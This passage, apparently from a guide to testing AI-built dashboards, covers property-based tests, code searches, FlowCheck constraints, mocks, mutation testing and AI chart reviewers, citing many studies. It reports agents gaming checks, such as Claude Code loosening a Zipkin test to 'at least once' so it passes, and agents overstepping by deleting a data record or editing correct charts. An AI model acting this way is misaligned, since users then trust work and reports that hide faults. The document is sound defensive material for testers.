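In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) applied a more thorough version of this test to GPT-5.2-Codex. They gave it 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent analyzed each dataset 100 times with the real data and 100 times with every column shuffled separately, which removes any relationship between the columns. Both sets of runs also included changes that shouldn't matter, such as renamed columns or a hint about the expected answer.

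In six of the 11 datasets, a "yes" was not well supported. In five of those, the agent's average answer on the real data was no, but a single run could still give a stray yes. In the sixth, the agent leaned towards yes with an average of 55.8, but its answers overlapped with those for shuffled data by more than the researchers' limit. Someone who runs an analysis only once cannot see either problem.

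### Generating the test data automatically

A hand-run list tries one or two changes of each kind. Property-based testing automates the search. The tester states a property, a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a program generates many inputs in an attempt to break it. In Hypothesis, a widely used library for Python, the rule about adding an order looks like this:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(0, 100_000)), st.integers(1, 100_000))
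def test_new_order_raises_total(amounts, extra):
    assert total(amounts + [extra]) == total(amounts) + extra
```

Hypothesis makes up 100 lists of amounts by default, adds one more order to each and compares the totals. When it finds a failure, it looks for a smaller input that also fails, which makes the cause easier to spot.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the rule. If `total` silently stops after 100 orders, this test will probably pass unless the tester asks for long lists, because Hypothesis's default lists are nearly always much shorter than that.

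A property can also be too weak. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the example of a sorting function that loses some of its numbers. The function will pass a test that checks only whether the output is in order. The test must also check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

AI models have become much better at writing these tests. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 could write correct tests for 21 per cent of the properties in the documentation studied. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how many planted bugs the models' tests could find. It used 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, all of which the libraries' own tests missed and ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger.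 A model got credit for a bug if its test failed on the faulty code and passed once that bug was removed. When told to use Hypothesis and to test everything in the documentation, the models found between 42.1 and 83.4 per cent of the bugs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2 per cent.

The instructions made a large difference. Without them, Opus 4.8 stopped after exposing one bug. Someone who wants a coding agent to test a dashboard this way should name the method and supply all the rules, instead of asking it to "find any problems".

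Naziri and colleagues tried the approach on ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler Clang. Using tests written by Claude Opus 5, they reported 180 bugs, of which 156 were wrong results and 24 were crashes, hangs or similar errors. The programs' maintainers have so far confirmed 65 as new bugs and rejected three reports. The researchers had filtered the failures carefully before reporting them. In a separate sample of 30 unfiltered failures, only nine were real, so testers can expect to spend time on false alarms.

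These results show that AI models can write useful tests, but most of the code they tested was not AI-written. *PBT-Bench* used bugs planted in established libraries, and people have worked on PostgreSQL for decades. The evidence on AI-written code is thinner. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) describes a system in which one model writes a program and another checks it against properties, returning a simple example of any violation. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) report that this approach raised the rate of correct first answers by 23.1 to 37.3 per cent compared with methods based on conventional tests.

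Tanaka and colleagues also compared the two kinds of test directly. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet to test 16 faulty solutions from a coding benchmark, once with properties and once with examples of inputs and correct outputs. Each kind caught 11 of the 16, and together they caught 13. The sample is tiny, but the result supports using known-answer datasets as well as changing the data.

People who don't read code can still supply the rules. *From Natural Language to Executable Properties for Property-based Testing of Mobile Apps* (Xiong, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns plain-language descriptions of how an app should behave into runnable tests. The tool translated 118 of 124 descriptions correctly with either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, both now old models.

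Once the tests exist, rerunning them takes little effort. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which is mainly about software that contains language models, recommends rerunning tests whenever the model, the prompt or the setting changes. For a dashboard, the obvious time to rerun them is after every edit.

The amounts added to the data should vary between runs. If a coding agent has seen a test that adds $1,000, the next run might add $1,037. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, includes a similar check for code that works only on the inputs in the tests. The auditor changes those inputs slightly and looks for a different result.

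### Wrong formulas that pass

A formula can be wrong and still respond correctly to every change on the list. Which errors the tests rule out depends on how they are combined. Suppose the correct total is S, but the tool displays aS + b, where a and b are fixed numbers. Adding a $1,000 order raises the display by 1,000a, which is correct only if a is 1. Doubling every amount changes the display to 2aS + b, which is twice the original only if b is 0. A tool that passes both tests therefore has neither error.

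A tool can respond correctly to some changes in the data and still include the wrong orders in its total. If the shop's definition of revenue leaves out cancelled orders but the tool counts them, adding an ordinary order still raises the total by the right amount, doubling the data still doubles the total, and the regional totals still add up to the overall total. To catch the error, the tester would have to think of adding a cancelled order and checking that the total stays the same.

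Different definitions can also pass the same test. In the film-rental example from the previous section, one way of calculating the average daily price gave $2.00 and another gave $1.50. If every price doubles, the results become $4.00 and $3.00, so both formulas pass a test that checks whether the average doubles too.

An AI model can suggest relations that the tester has missed. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that derive them from documentation, requirements or source code. For a suspect tool, requirements are safer to use than source code, because a model that reads code that wrongly counts cancelled orders may suggest that a cancelled order should raise the total.

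A tester who compares whole images also has to decide how many differing pixels to ignore. Smoothed edges or a slightly shifted label can change many pixels without altering the meaning, while a wrong digit in a headline may change only a few dozen. The tester can set a threshold by redrawing the unchanged data several times and noting the largest difference, but a threshold high enough to ignore this noise may also let the wrong digit through. It is therefore better to compare text and numbers directly than to compare their pixels.

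*An Empirical Study of Bugs in Data Visualization Libraries* (2025) found that charting libraries rely heavily on comparing each new picture with a stored reference image, which a person has to check by hand. Without that check, a reference image from an AI-built dashboard may already contain an error.

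## Checking the code and its tests

Changing the data exposes a fault only if the tool is in a state where the fault appears. For example, a chart might fall back to sample figures only during an outage, but a tester can find that fallback in the code at any time.

For each displayed value, the tester needs to know only which lines put it on the screen and where those lines got it, which doesn't require reading the whole program.

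### Searching for suspect lines

The quickest search is for the number shown on the screen. Searching the code of Steve's pension dashboard for "2008" would have found the headline typed into the HTML. Searching for several formats helps, since a figure displayed as "$65.7K" could be in the code as 65.7 or 65720. A match in the code that draws the page usually needs an explanation, while a match in a data file may be harmless.

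Other searches work without a particular number in mind. These commands, typed into a terminal, search every file in a folder called `src`:

```bash
grep -rnE '>[^<{]*[0-9][^<{]*<' src            # numbers typed into page text
grep -rnE 'Math\.random|random\.|faker' src    # invented values
grep -rniE 'sample|dummy|mock|fallback' src    # placeholder data
grep -rnE -A4 'catch|except' src               # what happens after an error
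grep -rnE '(\|\||\?\?) *(0|\[\])' src          # zero or an empty list as a default
```

Faker, in the second line, is a family of libraries that generate realistic fake names, addresses and amounts. The last line finds JavaScript such as `total || 0`, which gives zero when the total is missing.

Most matches will be harmless, so the tester has to check whether each value can reach the screen. A random number that picks a bar's colour doesn't matter, but one that fills in a missing month does. In an error handler, the lines after `catch` or `except` matter most. The handler is safe if those lines show the user a message or stop the program, but it needs changing if they return zero, an empty list or sample figures.

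These searches find suspicious patterns that are present in the code, but many faults come from something the code leaves out. The code that fetched only the first 100 of a shop's 530 orders contains none of these patterns. The searches would also miss an invented list of sales if the model had named it `data`.

Important figures are worth tracing back to their source. The tester finds the part of the page that displays the figure, then every line of code that writes to that part, and follows each variable back to a database query, an API call or a typed-in value. Often more than one line writes the figure, so a total may be right when the page loads but wrong after the user picks a filter.

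### Stating where a value should come from

Tracing by hand gets tedious when a button's code has several branches. FlowCheck, the tool that Vir and colleagues built for vibe-coded web apps, does it automatically, and the user doesn't have to read any code. It works in five steps:

1. FlowCheck gives a unique name to every button, box and label that lacks one, so that it can match what is on the page with the code that refers to it.
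2. The user opens the app and clicks on an action, such as the "Apply" button, and on whatever that action should update. A template on the screen turns the clicks into a sentence of the form "When I take this action, these update". The user can also pick from a list of the app's APIs and stored data.
3. FlowCheck writes the statement in a small formal language. Each statement is called a constraint.
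4. It translates the constraint into queries for CodeQL, an existing program that turns source code into a searchable database. The database records the order in which lines can run and where each value can travel.
5. The queries run against the code, and FlowCheck reports whether the constraint passed and which queries failed.

Every constraint has the same form:

**P(event | action) = 1 or 0**

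The rule P(w(cartCount) | A(addButton)) = 1 requires every click on "Add" to update the number of items in the cart. Here A(x) is a user's action on x, w(x) writes a value to x, and r(x) reads a value from x. The rule uses the notation of conditional probability, but the checker accepts only the values 1 and 0. A 1 means that the event must happen on every path the code can take after the action, and a 0 means that it must not happen on any path.

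### The promo-code constraint

The promotional-code box described earlier told customers "Discount applied!" without changing the total. The constraint for it is:

**P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1**

In words, every click on "Apply" must write a value to the total, and that value must come from the promo box. FlowCheck translates this into three queries, all of which have to succeed:

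| Query | What it looks for | Result on the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| `path_exists` | At least one path from the click that writes to the total | None |
| `all_paths_write` | Any path that ends without writing to the total | Both paths, for a valid code and an invalid one |
| `source_set` | Whether the written value comes from the promo box | There is no written value to trace |

The code writes only the success message, so the constraint fails. To make sure the discount survives a reload, the user would add a `persist` constraint, which requires the button's code to save the value and the page's loading code to read it back.

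The example also shows how easily a constraint can be wrong. Suppose someone repairs the program so that a valid promo code reduces the total, and the new total is displayed and saved. An invalid promo code correctly leaves the total unchanged, but because that path never writes to the total, the repaired program also fails under the published rules. It may fail the third query too, because the promo code only determines whether the old total is multiplied by 0.8 and isn't part of the calculation itself. A better constraint would name the stored cart total as the source, and the program would satisfy it by redrawing the total on every click, discounted or not. A failed constraint is therefore a reason to check both the program and the constraint.

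On a dashboard, the most useful source to name is the API's response. This constraint requires the order count to come from there whenever the page loads:

**P(w(orderCount, sources={r(api_result)}) | A(pageLoad)) = 1**

FlowCheck checks where a value comes from but not what the code does to it on the way. It would fail a count typed into the HTML, because no code sets it. It would pass the dashboard with 430 missing orders, since the 100 orders shown did come from the API, and it would also pass a discount of 80 per cent instead of 20. Finding the errors it passes requires reconciliation or a test that changes the data.

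### How well FlowCheck did against AI models

To test FlowCheck, Vir and colleagues had Claude Code build four apps modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack, each roughly 300 to 900 lines long. They wrote 14 to 21 constraints for each app, then guided an agent to break about half of them in subtle ways. FlowCheck flagged all 30 of the resulting violations, with no false positives.

The researchers also gave the broken code to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro. One prompt asked only whether there were any bugs, a second listed the features the app should have, and a third added a checklist of unusual cases. The best result was 26 of 30, from Claude with the third prompt.

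The models were good at finding faults visible in one place, such as a wrong value or a missing update. They were less reliable when a fault affected only one branch. In the Airbnb copy, the booking cost updated for up to four guests but not for more. The models also missed faults that involved two separate pieces of code. In the Amazon copy, applying a promo code reset a stored summary to zero, and the checkout then read that summary.

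However, the comparison favored FlowCheck. All the violations were of constraints that the researchers had already written down, and FlowCheck had those constraints, while the models had to work them out. Each model also ran only once with each prompt, so a difference of a few bugs could be luck. A fairer test would give the models the same constraints and ask which ones the code breaks.

A small follow-up on the Amazon copy came closest to that. The models learned the constraint language and wrote their own constraints before looking for bugs. Claude then found six of the seven bugs instead of five, DeepSeek found five instead of three, and Gemini found four instead of three. Writing the constraints seems to have helped even though only 34 to 44 per cent of Claude's were valid. The rest failed mostly because of syntax errors and invented names.

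The scoring also favours a tool that checks every path. One violation affected only "enterprise" users, and a model dismissed it because the app set every user's type to "free". If the model was right, no user could encounter the fault in the current version, though they might after the next edit.

FlowCheck's perfect detection of planted violations is weak evidence of how many natural failures it would catch. Of the 23 failures that the researchers had found in their earlier study of vibe-coded apps, FlowCheck could fully check only 11, even if a user thought of the right constraint for each. Others involve actions, such as dragging a card to an archive, that are hard to check without running the app. FlowCheck also can't fully check apps built with React or Vue, two popular frameworks that create most of the page while the app runs. The researchers have not yet studied whether vibe coders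 can write correct constraints.

For a simple app, though, it has one clear advantage over asking a model, because the same code and constraints always give the same result. A user can write the constraints once and recheck them after every edit.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

Many AI-built tools come with their own tests. How much passing them shows about whether the tool works depends on where the expected results came from, even though an agent's report that they all pass can sound like proof.

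Vir and colleagues point out that established test generators such as EvoSuite take their expected results from what the code does now. A model that writes tests after reading the code can do the same. Take the five awkward orders from the section on reconciliation, for which March revenue should be $1,111 but a query that joins orders to payments returns $1,021. These are two tests of that query:

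```python
assert march_revenue(orders) == 1021   # worked out from the code
assert march_revenue(orders) == 1111   # worked out from the definition
```

The first test gives false reassurance because it passes even though the query is wrong, while the second, better test fails. If somebody later corrects the query, an agent told to make all the tests pass might put the fault back to make the first test pass again.

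The tests' expected values should come from the written definition, and preferably a person should work them out by hand. If a model writes the tests, it should receive the definition and the data format before the code.

Tests can also leave out the case that matters. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in security repairs. Seven agent systems, all using the small and now old model GPT-4o-mini, attempted 150 tasks and produced 1,030 usable runs. In 170 of those runs, the researchers confirmed that the code passed the available functional checks but still had a security weakness.

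One task involved a program that built a system command from user input, which lets an attacker add their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous line. The tests passed because they included only harmless inputs.

The researchers chose the tasks to cover many kinds of failure, so 170 out of 1,030 is not a general failure rate. Security holes are also a different problem from wrong figures, but dashboard tests can have the same gap. For example, if every order in the test data has exactly one payment, the faulty revenue query will pass even with correct expected values.

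### Mocks that hide a broken link

A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a database or an API. Developers use mocks because they are fast, return the same result every time and can simulate events that are hard to arrange, such as an outage. But a mock may behave differently from the component it replaces.

Here is a test for the dashboard that loaded only 100 orders:

```js
test("total includes every order", async () => {
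  global.fetch = jest.fn().mockResolvedValue({
    json: async () => ({ data: [{ amount: 100 }, { amount: 250 }] })
  });
  expect(await orderTotal()).toBe(350);
});
```

The expected total is right, and the test passes. But the mock returns everything on one page, so the test never covers the case where the code fails. The test would also keep passing if the real API renamed its `amount` field, because the mock would still use the old name, but the dashboard would lose its figures.

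Coding agents add mocks more often than other contributors do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 to 2,168 public projects that had set up a coding agent. Among commits that changed tests, 36 per cent of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26 per cent of other contributors' commits.

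Part of that gap comes from differences between the projects that use agents most and the rest. Within projects that had at least 50 agent commits, the typical rates were 36 per cent for agent commits and 28 per cent for other commits. In projects with fewer, the difference was negligible. The other commits may also include AI-written code that carried no sign of an agent. Hora and Robbes identified mocks by names such as "mock", "stub" and "fake". They did not measure whether the tests were any worse, so the study is decent evidence that agents use more mocks, but not that they use too many.

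In *Executable but Unfaithful* (October 2026), Ning, Dong and colleagues examined whether AI-written mocks behave as they should. They took 165 sets of tests for real Java and Python projects, removed all the mock-related code, and asked six models and three coding agents to write replacements. They then checked whether the tests ran and how closely the new mocks matched the originals.

The agents could run the tests and revise their work, which improved the pass rate. DeepSeek-v4-pro on its own passed 44 per cent of the Java tests, while the three agents, all using that model, passed between 71 and 89 per cent. But the agents' settings for what a mock should return averaged only 69 out of 100 for accuracy in Java and 49 in Python. The score counts nearly any departure from the original as an error, though some may be harmless. Giving the agents more time raised the pass rate but not the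 accuracy.

The hardest part of a mock to get right was the values it returns, because they usually don't appear in the code under test. In a finance library, the original mock of a moving average returned realistic numbers with some gaps. An agent replaced them with a list of ones, and the test still passed because it checked only that the result had the right length.

Agents sometimes made a test pass by weakening it. A test for Zipkin, a tool that tracks requests through a computer system, required the program to ask for a database's version exactly twice. Claude Code first wrote a check for exactly one request, and the check failed. It then changed the check to "at least once" instead of restoring "exactly twice", so the test could no longer detect extra requests.

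An agent's changes to the test files are therefore worth reviewing along with its changes to the program. Deleted checks, skipped tests and conditions such as "at least once" or "any value" are worth questioning. For each source of data, at least one test should use a real copy of the database or API, with enough records to exceed any page limit.

Users can put a rule about mocks in the instruction file that a coding agent reads at the start of its work, such as "Use the test database for every displayed figure, and use mocks only to imitate outages." Few people do this. Hora and Robbes searched GitHub in October 2025 and found about 112,000 instruction files for Claude Code, of which some 102,000 mentioned tests but only 13,000 mentioned mocks. Agents may not follow such a rule, however. One project told agents never to mock anything except language models, but two of the five agent commits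 that added mocks there seemed to break the rule.

### Planting a fault

The most direct way to find out whether tests would catch a fault is to put one in. Programmers call this mutation testing. The tester makes a copy of the tool and confirms that it passes all the tests, then changes one line to introduce a fault and runs the tests again. If none fails, the tests can't detect that fault. The tester restores the line before trying another fault.

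For Steve's dashboard, the planted fault could be the original mistake:

```diff
- headline.innerText = peakYear(surplus);
+ headline.innerText = 2001;
```

Here 2001 is the correct year for the real data, so a test that loads the real data and looks for 2001 will still pass. Only a test that moves the peak to another year, like the one in the previous section, will fail as it should. The following faults suit a dashboard for a shop's orders:

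| Fault to plant | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| Replace a calculated figure with its current value | One that loads different data |
| Keep only the first 100 orders | One with more than 100 orders |
| Count cancelled orders as revenue | One that includes a cancelled order |
| Sort the values but not their labels | One that checks the value beside each label |
| Return zero when the database fails | One that cuts off the database and looks for an error message |
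| Delete the line that saves a change | One that reloads the page |

When the tests fail to catch a planted fault, you can usually tell from the fault which test is missing. Occasionally, the tests don't catch it because the change has no effect on the result. For example, replacing "more than zero" with "at least zero" in a sum of order amounts only adds orders worth nothing.

Ning and colleagues planted faults in programs to compare the AI-written tests with the originals. They had a model make small changes to how each program used its other components, such as repeating a call, dropping one or altering the information sent. They kept only faults that the original mocks' checks caught and the tests' ordinary checks missed. In Java, the agents' tests caught between 60 and 71 per cent of these faults, while tests written by GPT-5.5 without an agent caught 91 per cent. Most of that gap probably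 comes from the model, because the agents ran on DeepSeek, whose tests caught 69 per cent without an agent.

One of these cases involved MyBatis, a library that connects Java programs to databases. The original test checked that the code made one particular call and never made another. The AI-written test left out the second condition. Both tests passed on the correct program and caught a planted fault that repeated the permitted call, but only the original caught a fault that added the forbidden call.

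Planted faults are useful for other automatic checks too. A deliberately broken condition exposed the 67 empty checks in the agent system's audit described earlier.

Programs such as PIT for Java and Cosmic Ray for Python can plant many small faults automatically. These faults are generic, such as a plus swapped for a minus, so the tester should also plant a few by hand that match the likely mistakes in the tool being tested. A coding agent can then write tests for the faults that the existing tests missed, but a test written to catch one planted fault may catch nothing else. The tester can check for this by planting a different fault. If the first fault kept only 100 orders, the next could drop every order after the 250th.

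## Using AI models as reviewers

A tester can also show a dashboard to an AI model and ask whether anything on it contradicts the data. The request takes a minute. In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), 3 of 18 data visualization practitioners asked the model that produced the output, or another model, to check it or run tests.

Models can be good at finding faults. *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on judging AI-made copies of existing charts, and GPT-5.2 rejected 83.7 per cent of the faulty ones. But a useful reviewer must also accept correct displays, and many models often reject them.

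### The VisAudit benchmark

Liu, Kahirov and colleagues tested both abilities in *VisAudit* (October 2026). They started with sets of four matching items: plotting code, the chart it draws, a table of the data, and a written summary of what the chart should show. They then planted one to three flaws in the code, mostly with help from a Mistral AI model. The table and summary stayed correct, so they contradicted the flawed chart. The benchmark has 1,900 flawed charts and 300 correct ones.

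The reviewer is an agent that can read the files, edit and run the code, look at the new chart, and stop when it chooses. It works under three sets of instructions:

- **Flaw named:** the instructions describe what is wrong.
- **Flaw hidden:** the instructions state that something is wrong, but not what.
- **Open-ended:** the chart may or may not have a flaw, and the agent should not edit the code of a correct one. The 300 correct charts appear only here.

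A full repair restores every property that the flaw changed, such as a title, a plotted value or a legend entry. These are the percentages of flawed charts that each model fully repaired, and of correct charts that it left alone:

| Model | Flaw named | Flaw hidden | Open-ended | Correct charts left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.0 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63.1 | 45.6 | 47.0 | 63.3 |
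| Gemma 4 31B | 57.1 | 39.7 | 35.2 | 34.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 56.7 | 36.8 | 41.1 | 32.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1 | 30.8 | 32.9 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 60.2 | 27.7 | 26.4 | 72.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 35.1 | 25.1 | 26.4 | 33.0 |

Telling Claude Haiku what the flaw was doubled its repair rate, so finding the flaw is a large part of the difficulty. But Gemini still failed to fully repair about a third of the charts after being told what was wrong. The last column has to be read with the others, because an agent that made no edits would score 100 there without repairing anything.

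The list has no OpenAI models and only smaller ones from Anthropic and Google. Larger models would probably do better, though the studies below suggest they have some of the same problems.

The number of flaws matters too. With the flaws hidden, Gemini fully repaired 60.5 per cent of charts with one flaw and 39.7 per cent of charts with three. The kind of flaw matters even more. These are Gemini's rates on the charts with a single flaw, 40 of each kind:

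| Flaw | Named | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong title | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Series missing from the chart | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| Two series showing each other's data | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong axis label | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Two legend labels swapped | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| One wrong value | 70.0% | 55.0% |
| Colour that contradicts the summary | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Axis that cuts off data | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| Missing legend | 75.0% | 45.0% |
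| Wrong chart type | 52.5% | 40.0% |

Some of these failures may come from strict scoring. A corrected axis label counts only if its text matches the original apart from capitals and spacing, so a sensible label worded differently would fail.

The wrong value, which is the flaw most like a wrong figure on a dashboard, was 0.45, 1.6 or 2.25 times the correct one. Even for errors this large, the best result with the flaw hidden was 65 per cent, from Qwen. A short script that compares every plotted value with the table should find all such errors, so it makes more sense to have a model write and run that script than look for the wrong bar.

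### Reviewing 1,000 charts

In the open-ended test, 86 per cent of the charts had a flaw. Most organisations' charts are hopefully in better shape. Suppose a company lets Gemini 3.8 Flash review and edit 1,000 charts, of which 50 are flawed. At the rates measured in the open-ended test, this would happen:

| Outcome | Calculation | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed charts fully repaired | 48.2% of 50 | about 24 |
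| Flawed charts not fully repaired | the other 51.8% | about 26 |
| Correct charts edited | 36.0% of 950 | about 342 |
| Correct charts left with a changed property | 20.7% of 950 | about 197 |

The company would start with 50 faulty charts and could end up with 223, made up of the 26 that still had a flaw and the 197 originally sound charts that Gemini had changed. Some of those changes would be harmless, such as a reworded title, but somebody would have to check each one. The repaired charts would need checking too, because Gemini left the rest of a flawed chart unchanged only 75.2 per cent of the time.

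The result depends heavily on how many charts are flawed to begin with. If *f* is the flawed share, the repairs equal the unwanted changes when:

**0.482*f* = 0.207(1 − *f*)**

This gives an *f* of about 0.30. If fewer than 30 per cent of the charts are flawed, the agent changes correct charts more often than it repairs flawed ones. If half the changes to correct charts are harmless, the break-even point falls to about 18 per cent.

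Those figures are for an agent that doesn't know whether a chart has a flaw. Editing is much safer when a tester has already found the flaw through reconciliation and tells the agent what it is. Given that information, Gemini fully repaired 68.0 per cent of the charts, and on 97.3 per cent it left everything else unchanged.

### Asking for a verdict

If the agent can only report problems, it can't damage the 197 charts, but false reports take time to check. If Gemini reported a problem on all 50 flawed charts and on every correct chart that it would otherwise have edited, the tester would get 392 reports, and only 13 per cent of them would be right.

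Other models did better when asked only for a verdict. Wu and colleagues gave models 650 charts that AI-written code had drawn, either to reproduce an existing chart or to carry out a requested edit. Experts had judged about half of them faulty. The models had to accept or reject each one:

| Model | Task | Good charts accepted | Faulty charts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Edited chart | 95.1% | 64.0% |
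| Gemini 3 Pro | Reproduced chart | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Edited chart | 90.7% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Reproduced chart | 64.7% | 83.7% |

At Gemini 3 Pro's rates for edited charts, a review of the company's 1,000 charts would catch 32 of the 50 flawed ones and raise about 47 false alarms. A tester could check 79 reports in a reasonable time, but 18 flawed charts would go undetected. These models also had either a reference chart or a precise instruction to compare with, and a real dashboard might give the model less information.

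Several of the open models accepted nearly everything. Kimi-VL, for example, accepted every good edited chart but rejected only 3 per cent of the faulty ones. Asking a model up to nine times and taking the majority answer helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini somewhat, depending on the task, but did little for most of the open models. Before relying on any model's approval, a tester should try it on a few displays with planted faults and a few known to be correct.

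*LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found many false alarms when models had only the image. The researchers took 285 charts with misleading designs, removed the misleading feature from each, and asked three models to list any that remained, accepting an empty list as an answer. Claude Opus 4.5 listed 250 misleading features that weren't there, GPT-5.2 Pro listed 418, and Gemini 3 Flash listed 625, more than two per chart. The most common claim was that something was too small, which is partly a matter of opinion.

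The same three models correctly answered between 80 and 94 per cent of questions about reading charts, so a model can evidently read a chart well and still report faults that aren't there.

A model may also fail to notice a problem if nobody asks it to look. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026), agents did 140 tasks that relied on a chart, once with an accurate version and once with a misleading one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each failed 48 tasks with the misleading chart that they had completed with the accurate one. An agent's daily use of a dashboard without reporting a problem is therefore poor evidence that the dashboard is right.

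### Faults in the charting library

Looking at the rendered chart is still worthwhile, because charting libraries have bugs too. *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Data Visualization Libraries* examined 564 bugs that developers had fixed in five popular charting libraries, including Matplotlib and Chart.js. Of these, 225 produced a wrong chart and 199 caused a crash. These counts cover only known bugs, so they don't measure how often a library draws a chart incorrectly.

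One bug in ggplot2, a library for the R language, affected a plot of 53,940 diamonds by price and weight. The colour of each cell was supposed to show how many diamonds it contained, but the library gave many cells the wrong shade, so some combinations of price and weight looked far more common than they were. Recomputing the counts would not have exposed the error.

The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o, now an old model, could spot 100 of these wrong charts. They asked three times about each chart and counted the bug as found if at least two answers identified it:

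| What GPT-4o received | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| The image | 40 |
| The image and the code | 29 |
| The image, the code and a hint naming the faulty element | 57 |

Adding the code helped GPT-4o find 13 bugs it had missed with the image alone, but it then missed 24 it had found before. The researchers suspect that comparing the code with the picture distracted the model from looking for visible oddities. With two separate requests, one with the code and one without, GPT-4o would have found 53 bugs in total.

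The hints came from bug reports, so a tester wouldn't normally have them. A tester could get some of the same benefit by asking about one element at a time, starting with the title, then each axis, the legend and each series. GPT-4o also missed wrong trends and small shifts in position, so measuring the drawn shapes is a better check for those.

However, every chart in this experiment was faulty. A model that always answered "incorrect" would have found all 100 bugs, so the results can't be used to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

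### What to give the reviewer

Liu and colleagues also tested what happened when they withheld part of the evidence. They did this for two models, with the flaws hidden. These are the percentages of charts fully repaired:

| Withheld | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.7 | 27.7 |
| Data table | 38.8 | 24.5 |
| Written summary | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Plotting code | 9.4 | 10.2 |

The summary mattered much more than the table, partly because the chosen flaws included some that a table of numbers can't reveal, such as a line that should have been blue or a chart that should have had bars. The summaries were also detailed, typically 285 words long, and may have repeated some of the data. For a dashboard whose main risk is a wrong total, the source data would surely matter more than it did here.

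An agent without the code had to rebuild the whole chart, and it almost always changed something else in the process. This shows that an agent needs the code to make a careful repair, but it doesn't show that an agent needs the code to notice a fault.

The best choice of evidence therefore depends on which faults the tester is looking for:

| Evidence | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can't reveal |
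|---|---|---|
| Image only | A headline that contradicts its chart, a missing legend | A wrong total that appears consistently across the page |
| Image and code | Typed-in figures, sample data, a chart that doesn't match its code | Missing records, if the code looks reasonable |
| Image, source data and a written statement of intent | Wrong totals, missing records, false labels | A mistake in the statement itself |

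A model should have been able to catch the error in Steve's pension dashboard from the image alone, because the headline contradicted the chart. It would need the source data to discover that a dashboard had left out 430 of a shop's 530 orders. It would also need the rule that revenue excludes cancelled orders to catch a total that included them. The definition that a tester writes for reconciliation can serve as the statement of intent if the tester adds a line for each chart saying what it should show.

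These are best as separate requests, given what happened when GPT-4o received the image and the code together. For the request that includes the data, something like this would do:

> Calculate each displayed figure from the attached data, using the attached definitions. For every disagreement, list the displayed value, your value and the query you ran. If there are none, reply "no disagreement found". Do not comment on the design or change any files.

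### Agents that repair the data

Sometimes the display follows its data correctly, but the data are wrong. Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization*, tested whether models could find and fix such problems. Their August study used 100 records of emergency calls, in which they planted five defects:

- two fields that gave different times for the same call
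- a missing value in a column where every other value was 1
- one pair of coordinates attached to different places
- a ZIP code with letters in it
- an extra comma that pushed values into the wrong columns

Researchers gave GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a data file and a chart made from it. When a model struggled, a researcher added hints for up to 15 minutes, such as which two fields should agree.

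Working alone, the four models succeeded in only two of the 20 combinations of model and defect. Both successes involved the disagreement over times, which GPT-5 fixed unaided and GPT-4 fixed after a hint. All four noticed the missing value, but none filled it in correctly; Claude, for example, entered "Unknown" in a column of ones.

The researchers also split the work among five agents, which detected problems, reviewed them, planned repairs, carried them out and checked the results. This helped in a few cases. With this setup, GPT-4o and GPT-4 filled in the missing value without hints but, according to the change log, they did so by using the column's median. The median was right only because all the other values in the column were identical. In a column of order amounts, the same method would have put an invented figure into the records.

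No version repaired the extra comma or the conflicting locations. In one run, Claude handled the bad ZIP code by deleting the entire record, and the checking agent noticed. Without that check, a dashboard would have shown one fewer call, with no sign of a problem.

The study is small and preliminary, with one example of each defect, and three of the four models are now old. But some of the difficulty would remain for any model. If two fields disagree about when a call came in, the file may not show which is right. In that case, someone has to find the original record or ask a person who knows.

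### Permission to report and permission to edit

An AI reviewer should start with read-only access. Telling it to leave correct charts alone isn't enough, because the agents in VisAudit had that instruction and often misjudged which charts were correct. The tester can enforce this restriction by giving the reviewer a copy of the tool or an account that can't save changes.

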